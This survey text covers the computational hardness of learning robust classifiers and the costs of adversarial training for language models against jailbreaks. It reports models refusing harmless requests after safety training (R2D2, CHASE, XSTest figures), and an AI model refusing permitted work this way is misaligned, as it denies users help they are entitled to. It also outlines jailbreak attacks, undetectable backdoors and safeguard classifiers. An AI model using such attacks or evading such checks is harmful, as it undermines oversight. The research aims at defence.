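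## When learning a robust classifier is computationally intractable

Robust training can fail even when an accurate and robust classifier exists and the training set contains enough information to identify it, because finding it may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, included this among four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

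1. The task has no robust solution at all.
2. A robust classifier is possible, but learning it would take an impractical number of examples.
3. A modest training set contains enough information to find one, but the search would take too long.
4. An efficient method exists, and researchers have yet to discover it.

People recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that robust classifiers for images exist. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model supports the explanation that learning one takes too much data, although the extra data it requires grow only as the square root of the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues gave further evidence against that explanation and constructed a task for which learning a robust classifier is computationally intractable, at least for a broad family of algorithms.

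### How few examples exhaustive search needs

Suppose a learner has a finite set F of candidate classifiers, one of which has a robust error of at most δ. The learner computes the worst-case errors of every candidate on the training set and keeps the best one. Bubeck and colleagues prove that it reaches a robust error of at most δ + δ′ with a number of examples of order

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|F|$$

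The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because each additional example eliminates a constant share of the bad ones. If one candidate is perfectly robust, any candidate with a robust error above 5% has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on n examples. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, 14,000 examples are enough to eliminate all the bad ones with 99% confidence. But a computer that tested a billion billion candidates per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to test them all.

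Bubeck and colleagues extend the result to infinite families of data distributions, including those that a neural network can generate from random noise. The bound on the number of examples then grows roughly as the network's number of weights times its number of layers. This growth is modest, but the bound can still be large. For a generator with ten million weights, it exceeds ten million examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

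Hanneke and Shaeiri's worst-case theorem is stronger evidence against a general shortage of data, but it doesn't bound the computation required. Montasser's similar method can need exponentially many calls to an exact robust risk minimiser, and each call may itself be intractable.

Exhaustive search may be impossible in principle. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that, with real-valued inputs, finding a single candidate classifier's worst-case error means checking infinitely many perturbations. A computer can find this error only if the candidates have some helpful structure, such as a known Lipschitz constant.

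### Learning from averages alone

Theorists usually prove that a learning problem has no fast algorithm by relying on an unproven assumption or by restricting the kind of algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues restricted the algorithm to the statistical query model. In this model, the learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class, with an error of at most τ, but never sees individual examples. A learner with real data could estimate such an average from about 1/τ² examples.

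Many standard methods fit this model, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. Adversarial training also fits it when each update follows the average gradient over a large batch, because each altered image depends only on the original, its label and the current parameters.

Bubeck and colleagues' task hides the robust information in a few secret directions of a d-dimensional space.

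1. Construct two distributions of a single number that have the same low moments but hardly overlap. For example, let A be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let B be 0 with probability 2/3 and −1.73 or +1.73 with probability 1/6 each. In both cases the average is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a standard normal distribution. Using about m points, placed at the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials and slightly blurred, makes at least the first m moments agree. The two sets of points are then about 1/√m apart.
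2. Choose a secret k-dimensional subspace from an exponentially large collection of nearly perpendicular ones. In its k directions, the first class follows A and the second follows B. In every other direction, both classes are standard normal noise.
3. Add one more input value, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second.

The added value makes standard learning trivial, since a threshold at ρ/2 classifies every unmodified input correctly. An adversary with a budget above ρ can erase this difference. A classifier built using the secret subspace can ignore the added value and check whether most of the k hidden values fit A or B. To fool it, the adversary must move most of them by about 1/√m each, a total distance of about √(k/m), which can be a large constant. Exhaustive search over the subspaces finds such a classifier using on the order of d examples.

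A statistical query learner has to find the subspace from averages. A query designed for the wrong subspace gets almost the same answer as it would on pure noise, because the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and the low moments match. Each query therefore tests only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Bubeck and colleagues prove that learning a robust classifier requires a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even if the answers are more precise than averages over any polynomial number of examples.

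This bound needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour classification to fail as well, since an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions, but they have no proof. The known problems that are hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for others involve linear equations over finite fields. For example, a learner that sees only averages needs exponentially many queries to find a hidden parity rule, but one that sees the examples can solve the equations directly. The hidden-subspace task uses real numbers, and an efficient algorithm for it would surprise specialists.

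### Hiding the label with cryptography

A second 2018 paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption, that factoring large numbers is hard. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's classification task, an input from the first class is a 0 followed by the generator's output, and an input from the second is a 1 followed by a random string.

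The first bit reveals the label. If an adversary sets that bit to 0, a classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which no efficient learner can do. This is easy with a secret number called a trapdoor, so an efficient robust classifier exists for someone who knows the number.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that this classifier is efficient only against a fixed number of flipped bits. The trapdoor recognises only exact outputs, so the classifier has to try every combination of bits that the adversary may have flipped. There are 166 million ways to flip three bits in a 1,000-bit string and about 3 × 10²³ ways to flip ten.

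They solve this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that it can be recovered after some of the encoded bits change. They also use a pseudorandom function, which can be built from a pseudorandom generator. The function assigns a bit F(x) to every string x, and these bits look random to anyone without the secret key.

For example, let x = 10 and F(x) = 1. An input from the first class encodes 101, which is x followed by F(x). An input from the second class encodes 100, which is x followed by the opposite bit. The simplest code repeats every bit five times, and the label goes in front.

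| Class | Label | Encoded message |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 11111 00000 11111 |
| Second | 1 | 11111 00000 00000 |

An adversary who may flip two bits can change the label and one other bit. A majority vote within each block of five still recovers the message, and a classifier with the key can check whether the last bit equals F(10). Without the key, the learner would have to predict F on strings it has never seen, and can do no better than guess.

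In a realistic version, x has hundreds of bits, so the same string practically never appears twice. The learner still lacks time rather than data. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so a few hundred examples would identify a 256-bit key, but nobody can search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. With a better code, the classifier that uses the key withstands changes to one eighth of all bits. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

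Gourdeau and colleagues show that repeating the bits of each input and adding the label turns any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense into a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. The proof relies on a slightly weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

### Efficient robust classifiers that do not exist

In the example above, an efficient robust classifier exists because the key is short. Degwekar and colleagues also replace F with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing, whatever short key it receives. A classifier with unlimited computation can decode the message, compute g and answer correctly, but an efficient one can't compute g, so no efficient robust classifier exists. Such functions provably exist, since a randomly chosen one will do. However, generating the labelled examples also requires computing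 g, a drawback that variants based on one-way functions avoid.

Another task shows that the size of the perturbation can determine whether an efficient robust classifier exists. The first class consists of m-bit strings that satisfy a hidden set of parity equations, and the second consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can recover the equations from unmodified examples and generate new examples of both classes. If the adversary flips some bits at random, the learner faces learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

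With a trapdoor, an efficient classifier can withstand about 0.1√m flipped bits, while one with unlimited computation can withstand 0.1m. For m = 10,000, these numbers are 10 and 1,000. An efficient classifier that is robust to the smaller number of flips exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. Under a stronger assumption about such codes, no efficient classifier is robust to the larger number.

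### From a hard task back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, one can use the task to build a one-way function.

1. Let the adversary perturb random inputs from both classes.
2. A robust classifier still labels nearly all of them correctly, so the two perturbed distributions hardly overlap.
3. No efficient learner can tell these distributions apart, because that would give it a robust classifier for this adversary.
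4. A known theorem turns any two distributions that are far apart but efficiently indistinguishable into a one-way function.

If the task meets some further conditions, the construction gives a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either robust classifiers are easy to learn or the difficulty of learning them can be used for cryptography. They would be very surprised if photographs led to a new encryption scheme, so they suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier probably also have an efficient algorithm for finding it.

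Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem does not make hard robust learning tasks unlikely in general. The optimism about photographs depends on the intuition that they do not contain hidden cryptography. The theorem also counts a task as hard only if one efficient adversary can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 does not fit this definition, since the best networks reach a robust accuracy of about 74% and guessing would give 10%. A task on which learners get stuck at 74% could still be hard in a weaker sense that has no consequences for cryptography.

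### Polynomial threshold functions

The tasks so far were designed to be hard, but some hardness results cover classes of functions that theorists study for other reasons. One such class is the polynomial threshold functions, which label an input by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial threshold function of degree 1 is a linear classifier, also called a halfspace. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, assume that some function in the class makes no robust errors at an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The learner must find a function from the same class with a small robust error at the budget ε/γ, so γ measures how much robustness the learner gives up for speed.

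For degree 1, they give an efficient algorithm with γ = 1, so the guarantee covers the whole original budget. For degree 2, their algorithm achieves a γ of order √log d, where d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072, √log d is about 2.8, so the guarantee covers about a third of the original budget, ignoring an unspecified constant. They also prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that learning is hard whenever γ grows more slowly than some fixed power of log d, so no efficient algorithm can do much better. With γ = 1, it is hard even to reach a constant robust error below one quarter. Without an adversary, efficient algorithms exist for every fixed degree.

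The difficulty comes from finding the worst perturbation. For a linear function, the adversary can choose the direction of each change separately. In a quadratic function, the changes interact. Suppose the adversary wants to maximise

$$-(z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_1z_3)$$

where each change z lies between −ε and ε. Each of the three terms is largest when its two changes have opposite signs, but three numbers cannot all differ in sign from one another. The maximum is therefore ε², not 3ε². With thousands of changes and conflicting pairs, finding the best combination is a well-known NP-hard problem. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm solves a convex relaxation instead, at the cost of exceeding the budget by the factor γ.

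The hardness result applies to learners that must output a function from the same class and handle any data distribution. A learner might still succeed if it can output a function outside the class (an improper learner) or rely on well-behaved data.

### Boolean conjunctions

Gourdeau and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest classes in learning theory. A monotone conjunction is true only when all of a certain set of input bits are 1. For uniformly random inputs of n bits, they prove that an efficient robust learner exists if the adversary can flip at most on the order of log n bits. If the adversary can flip more, no learner succeeds with a polynomial number of examples, even with unlimited computation.

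Suppose, for example, that the inputs have 1,000 bits and the target is one of two conjunctions, each of 40 bits, with no bits in common. Either conjunction is true for about one input in a trillion, so a learner given a million examples will almost certainly see only the label "false" and cannot determine which conjunction is the target. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of the second conjunction's 40 bits set to 1. On these inputs, an adversary who can flip 20 bits can make the second conjunction true while the first stays false. The learner's output at that point must be wrong for one of the two possible targets, so its robust error, averaged over both, is at least about one quarter.

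This argument depends on the definition of robust error. Gourdeau and colleagues require the classifier to match the true label of the altered input, which may differ from the label of the original. The usual definition uses the original's label, so a classifier that always answers "false" is wrong only when the original input satisfies the target, which happens once in a trillion cases.

They also prove that, under this definition, no interesting class is robustly learnable against an adversary who flips a single bit if the data can have any distribution. Suppose the first two bits are always equal and the label copies one of them. No example reveals which bit it copies, but the two possible rules disagree once either bit is flipped. This result doesn't contradict Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, which uses the usual definition and compares the classifier's answer with the original label.

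### Halfspaces and Gaussian data

Awasthi and colleagues' efficient algorithm for halfspaces assumes that some halfspace is perfectly robust. When no halfspace fits all the labels, the learner can only try to come close to the best one, which is called agnostic learning. The fastest known method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) observe in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that this classifier can be fragile even though the halfspace it approximates is robust.

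A classifier's boundary volume is the share of inputs within ℓ2 distance r of a point with a different predicted label, and it measures how fragile the classifier is. Robust error is at most standard error plus boundary volume. One fragile classifier outputs the sign of the product of 100 input values, each with a standard normal distribution. The sign changes whenever any one value crosses zero, and for 55% of inputs at least one value lies within 0.01 of zero. For a halfspace through the origin, only 0.8% of inputs are that close to the boundary.

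Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm fits the polynomial under an added constraint that limits how often random noise may change the output. It then divides the space into four regions, converts the polynomial into labels using a different threshold in each, and relabels any point whose label differs from that of most random points nearby. The resulting classifier's error exceeds that of the best halfspace by at most order η, and its boundary volume is of order r + η. The algorithm works for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and runs in time about d^(1/η²), like the fastest non-robust method.

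*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026), a November preprint, extends this from halfspaces to every sufficiently robust target function, for Gaussian data. A function has boundary profile K if, for every r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within distance r of its boundary. K is constant for halfspaces and balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets in d dimensions. The paper's algorithm learns a classifier whose error is within η of that of the best function with profile K, and the share of inputs within r of the classifier's boundary is of order Kr. If Kr is at most of order η, the algorithm runs in time about d^(K²/η²), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the statistical query lower bound for learning the same functions without a robustness requirement.

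Their method avoids the NP-hard search for the worst perturbation. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one additional variable a, under the constraint

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|\le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a)$$

so that moving the input by some distance can never change Q by more than raising or lowering a by the same distance. For every y within r of x, it follows that

$$Q(x,-r)\le Q(y,0)\le Q(x,r)$$

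The two outer values limit the effect of any perturbation, and the algorithm can compute them directly. It keeps the gap between them small on average. This constraint is convex, so the fitting problem remains tractable, although the full algorithm needs a slightly relaxed version of the constraint. Lange and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, with proposing the additional variable.

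These algorithms are efficient only in that their running time is polynomial in d for fixed η. With d = 3,072 and η = 0.1, d^(1/η²) is about 10³⁴⁹. The theorems are still informative because learning the same targets without robustness takes about as long. They are consistent with the hidden-subspace and cryptographic results, in which standard learning is easy only because one fragile input value reveals the label. The data in those results are not Gaussian, and Lange and colleagues compare their learner only with robust functions, which cannot use such a value.

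### Which resource runs out

The results differ in whether the learner lacks examples or time.

| Robust learning task | Examples needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, ℓ∞ adversary | up to about √d times as many as standard learning | short |
| Conjunctions, more than order log n flipped bits, altered inputs judged by their true labels | more than any polynomial in n | not the obstacle |
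| Hidden subspace | order d | exponential for statistical query algorithms |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | about as many as the key has bits | more than any polynomial, if one-way functions exist |
| Degree-2 threshold functions, output from the same class | polynomial | more than any polynomial, under standard assumptions, unless the learner accepts a smaller budget |
| Halfspaces, Gaussian data, no perfect fit | about d^(1/η²) | about the same as without robustness |

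Lange and colleagues' result for general robust functions also relies on the data being Gaussian to limit the number of examples needed. If the data can consist of exponentially many widely spaced points, every labelling of them is robust, so the labels of some points give no information about the labels of the others. The learner then has to see most of the points. Standard learning is just as hard in this case, so the difficulty does not come from the adversary.

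### Adversaries with limited computation

The usual definition of robust error counts every harmful perturbation, even if no attacker could find it. Most encryption, by contrast, is secure only because breaking it would take too long. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove that a classifier can gain security in the same way.

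The construction starts with any classifier that has a low standard error but is vulnerable to changes in a few input values. Each input x comes with a short digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with a public key. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier answers as the original would, and otherwise it rejects the input. An adversary who alters x has to forge a signature for the altered version, which no efficient algorithm can do. Harmful perturbations still exist, because an adversary with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one fits.

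The classifier also has to receive the public key. Garg and colleagues attach a new key to every input and protect it with an error-correcting code, so a small perturbation cannot replace it with the adversary's key.

This classifier resists attack by abstaining, which is of little use in a car that has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore construct another task in which the classifier must always give one of two labels. The classifier's error is almost zero against efficient adversaries and about one half against adversaries with unlimited computing power. They also prove that any such gap requires problems in NP whose hard instances are easy to generate.

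Ordinary photographs have no signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers can benefit in a similar way. If known attacks failed, that would be weak evidence that they can, since many defences seemed robust until Croce and Hein tested them with AutoAttack.

Limits on computation can also stop users from detecting that a classifier has been tampered with. Lange and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, then control the output by making a tiny change to the input. For Gaussian data, Lange and colleagues suggest labelling new random inputs with the suspect classifier and training a replacement on them with their robust algorithm. The replacement has a small boundary volume whether or not the original was robust, which limits what a backdoor can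 do even if nobody detects it.

### Whether photographs are a hard case

No theorem shows that robust classification of photographs is computationally hard. Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question for their thesis in 2018, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like. The work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced such a theorem, and mainly adds efficient algorithms for idealised data. Lange and colleagues write that robustness remains far out of reach for large practical systems.

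The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs predict the label and are easy to reverse, like the input value that reveals the label in Bubeck and colleagues' construction. But the hardness proofs also need the remaining information to be hidden so well that no efficient learner can find any of it. This doesn't seem true of photographs. Their shapes and outlines remain informative under attack, and adversarially trained networks learn to use them.

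Human vision is an efficient classifier that is robust at least to small perturbations, which shows that such classifiers exist. It is weaker evidence that they are easy to learn, because people's visual abilities depend on evolution as well as on their own experience.

Progress on CIFAR-10 also counts against the strongest form of the computational explanation. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote, the best defence had a robust accuracy below 50%, which they cited as a sign of how little progress defenders had made. By 2024, the best networks had reached about 74% using the same basic algorithm with more images and larger networks. In the cryptographic tasks, an efficient learner would have done no better than guessing. A weaker form of the explanation remains possible, in which most images are easy to classify robustly and the rest require computation that grows very quickly. The slow gains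 that Bartoldson and colleagues predict would be consistent with this, but equally consistent with an inefficient training method.

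## The costs of robust training in language models

Developers also use adversarial training on language models, mainly so that a model refuses harmful requests however a user words them. This takes extra computation, as it does for image classifiers, but the loss of performance is different. A robust chat model often scores almost as well as before on exam questions but refuses many harmless requests.

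### How text changes the problem

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can only insert, remove or replace whole tokens. A list of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. PGD cannot search these sequences directly, because a small step away from one token usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token.

An attacker on a language model is also not limited to perturbations with a small norm. A user can reword a request completely without changing its meaning, or reverse its meaning by adding the word "not". Researchers therefore define the perturbation set by a procedure, such as adding a short string to a request, but no such set covers everything a user might type.

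The failure is usually a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. For a harmful request x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

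where the perturbation δ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The first term rewards the safe answer and the second penalises the harmful one. The last term is ordinary training on useful conversations (x_u, y_u). Without it, a model can do well by refusing everything, and Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced this kind of loss, found that models did so. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses the term over-refusal for the milder case, in which refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones.

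### Searching for text or perturbing embeddings

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, searches for adversarial text throughout training. Xhonneux and colleagues instead take ten PGD steps on the token embeddings. FreeLB also perturbs these embeddings, but to improve accuracy. Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT uses the loss above. Their other method, CAPO, doesn't need to train on useful conversations because its loss keeps the model close to its original version.

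The table gives their counts of forward and backward passes. The last column, calculated from their batch sizes, compares each run with the same run without attacks.

| Method | Passes per altered input | Passes in the whole run | Multiple of the run without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (text search) | 2,570 | 165.6 million | 144 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 20 | 0.23 million | 2.1 |
| CAPO (embeddings) | 20 | 0.55 million | 6.0 |

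CAT has a low multiple because it attacks only harmful requests, which make up about one in eight training examples. The 299-fold saving over R2D2 that Xhonneux and colleagues advertise is for CAPO. The same counts give a factor of about 700 for CAT, but much of that comes from a shorter run with smaller batches.

The savings in GPU time are smaller than the savings in passes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Parallel processing probably explains most of the difference, because a text search can test many candidates at once and the pass count ignores this.

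Developers apply these methods after a model's main training, so the overhead applies only to this last stage. Sheshadri and colleagues' runs all took less than 12 hours. R2D2 needed eight GPUs, and the others used one each. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation needed to search for adversarial text as the reason for working with embeddings.

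### Refusals that exam scores do not show

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models of 2 to 7 billion parameters before and after training. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversational answers out of ten. The harmless requests are 40 commands in the same style as the harmful ones. GCG and PAIR are automated attacks.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
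|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100% → 100% | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

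MMLU scores fell by less than four points, while conversational quality fell by up to a fifth. The attack results come from only 40 requests, so a single answer changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Exam scores can be misleading because a model can do well on exams while refusing many harmless requests. R2D2, an adversarially trained model, scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly more than Zephyr-7B, a comparable model without adversarial training, but it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests it was given. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the same request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

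When MMLU questions were formatted as a user's messages in a chat, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 and a CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. Evaluators usually run MMLU without this formatting, which hides these refusals.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings. The results ranged from a very robust model that was useless to a less robust one that scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU. Changing the weight β in TRADES has a similar effect on image classifiers. The main text and appendix of the Gemma paper contradict each other on whether a larger perturbation budget makes the models more or less robust.

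### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, the values a model computes in its inner layers. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and four layers, and compared the result with plain refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse the same harmful requests without any perturbation. The attack figures below are averages over the six tests they ran on Llama3-8B, one of which used the unaltered request.

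| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Average attack success | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% | – |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 1 |
| With perturbed embeddings and activations | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 9 |

Plain refusal training achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks, with no measurable drawback. The perturbations removed about two thirds of the remaining successes, but they required nine times the computation and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Perturbations contributed much more in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3 without attacks gave almost no robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed evasive answers.

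### Results under a wider set of attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to perturbed embeddings and robustness to adversarial text, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models. *MixAT* (2025) retested the existing methods more strictly, counting a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded, much as AutoAttack does for images. It also used XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are the results for Zephyr-7B.

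| Training | MMLU | XSTest requests answered | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 54.8% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Perturbed activations, retrained | 55.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 56.4% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with text search | 55.9% | 56.4% | 7.5% |

The models' MMLU scores differ by less than two points, but the share of XSTest requests they answered ranges from a third to nearly all. The model trained with perturbed activations kept most of its XSTest score, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 81.0% to 50.3%.

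The MixAT method rewords each harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. Models trained with it were more robust than R2D2 and CAT models and answered more harmless requests, so part of the over-refusal in those earlier models came from the training method and was avoidable. Adding a text search halved the remaining failures, but it took eight times the computation and lowered the share of XSTest requests answered by 18 percentage points. Results also vary by model, and on Llama3-8B MixAT reduced that share from 98.0% to 40.0%.

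### Reasoning models and recent refusal rates

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety training could damage this ability. *AdvChain* (2025) trains such models to correct themselves when their reasoning goes wrong. After this training, scores on mathematics and programming fell by at most two points, and one rose.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
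| Math-500 | 92.80 → 93.40 | 97.00 → 96.20 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.30 → 49.33 | 71.35 → 69.50 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.60 → 36.50 | 53.03 → 52.40 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a loss of two percentage points is less than one problem per attempt. *AdvChain* also reports fewer refusals of harmless prompts than with conventional safety training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also uses reasoning to reduce over-refusal, by training the model to consider a harmful reading of a request without letting that reading determine the answer.

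Other recent training methods still cause many refusals of harmless prompts. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against a reinforcement-learning attacker. The model complied with more than 60% of harmless XSTest prompts in factual categories, but refused more than 70% of those that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. It answered only 6 of the 25 figurative prompts (24%). *CHASE* defends this pattern on the ground that attackers often use fictional settings, but the refusals also hinder people who want help with a novel.

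A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 language models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Airavata, the model with the highest refusal rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests.

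With 21 models, the 95% interval for this correlation is about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. Comparing models also cannot show what happens when a developer makes one model more robust.

### Larger models and more training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how size affects robustness by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly as classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to below 20% for the largest. On spam, it was higher for a 6.7-billion-parameter model than for a 124-million-parameter one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also notes that size alone does not consistently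 improve robustness.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. This is compatible with the finding, described earlier, that larger models need less computation for robust training relative to their original training.

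Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments. This is probably because the attacks added a few tokens without changing the original text. A classifier can be both accurate and robust by ignoring the added tokens, whereas an image perturbation changes the pixels that the classifier needs. The result therefore does not show whether robustness to rewording would lower accuracy. No model became reliably robust when the attack moved the added text from the end of the prompt to the beginning.

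Howe and colleagues found that doubling the computation used for adversarial training on a model of fixed size increases the computation an attacker needs, but less than doubles it. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it, but this projection goes well beyond the model sizes they tested.

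More data helped robustness in search models, which rank documents by how well they match a query. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 30,000 to 480,000 examples. Robustness depended more on the amount of data, and ordinary ranking quality more on model size, so improving both requires more of each. They estimate that improving both by 10% would require expanding a leading 7-billion-parameter model to 175 billion parameters and training it on ten times the data. This estimate is very uncertain because they based their scaling curves on models with at most 87 million parameters. Adjusting the weights of the two goals during training required fewer resources and made scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient.

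### A separate classifier around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a second model to check its conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained classifiers to block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

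Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They began with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was more robust than their version of the earlier system but used about 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute in two ways.

- A small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier costs a third as much as the larger one, so the pair costs about 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. With newer models and other optimisations, the total fell by a factor of 5.4.
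- Linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations the guarded model has already computed, replaced the small classifier and supported the larger one. The total was then 40 times lower than for the single classifier.

If the 23.7% overhead also applies to their version of the earlier system, the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

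These refusal rates are not comparable with the much higher XSTest results, because ordinary traffic rarely comes close to the one subject that these classifiers cover, whereas every XSTest prompt is borderline by design. Adversarial training requires extra computation only once, while a classifier requires it for every answer. Attackers can also target the classifier, so it needs robust training too.

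### Gaps in the evidence

Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models of 70 billion parameters or more, and the largest model in *MixAT* has 32 billion. Anthropic's two papers report costs for large commercial models, but only for the classifiers around them. The refusal rates in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reflect all the training that each developer used, so they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. None of these studies show whether current frontier models would lose more or less from adversarial training than the small open models do.

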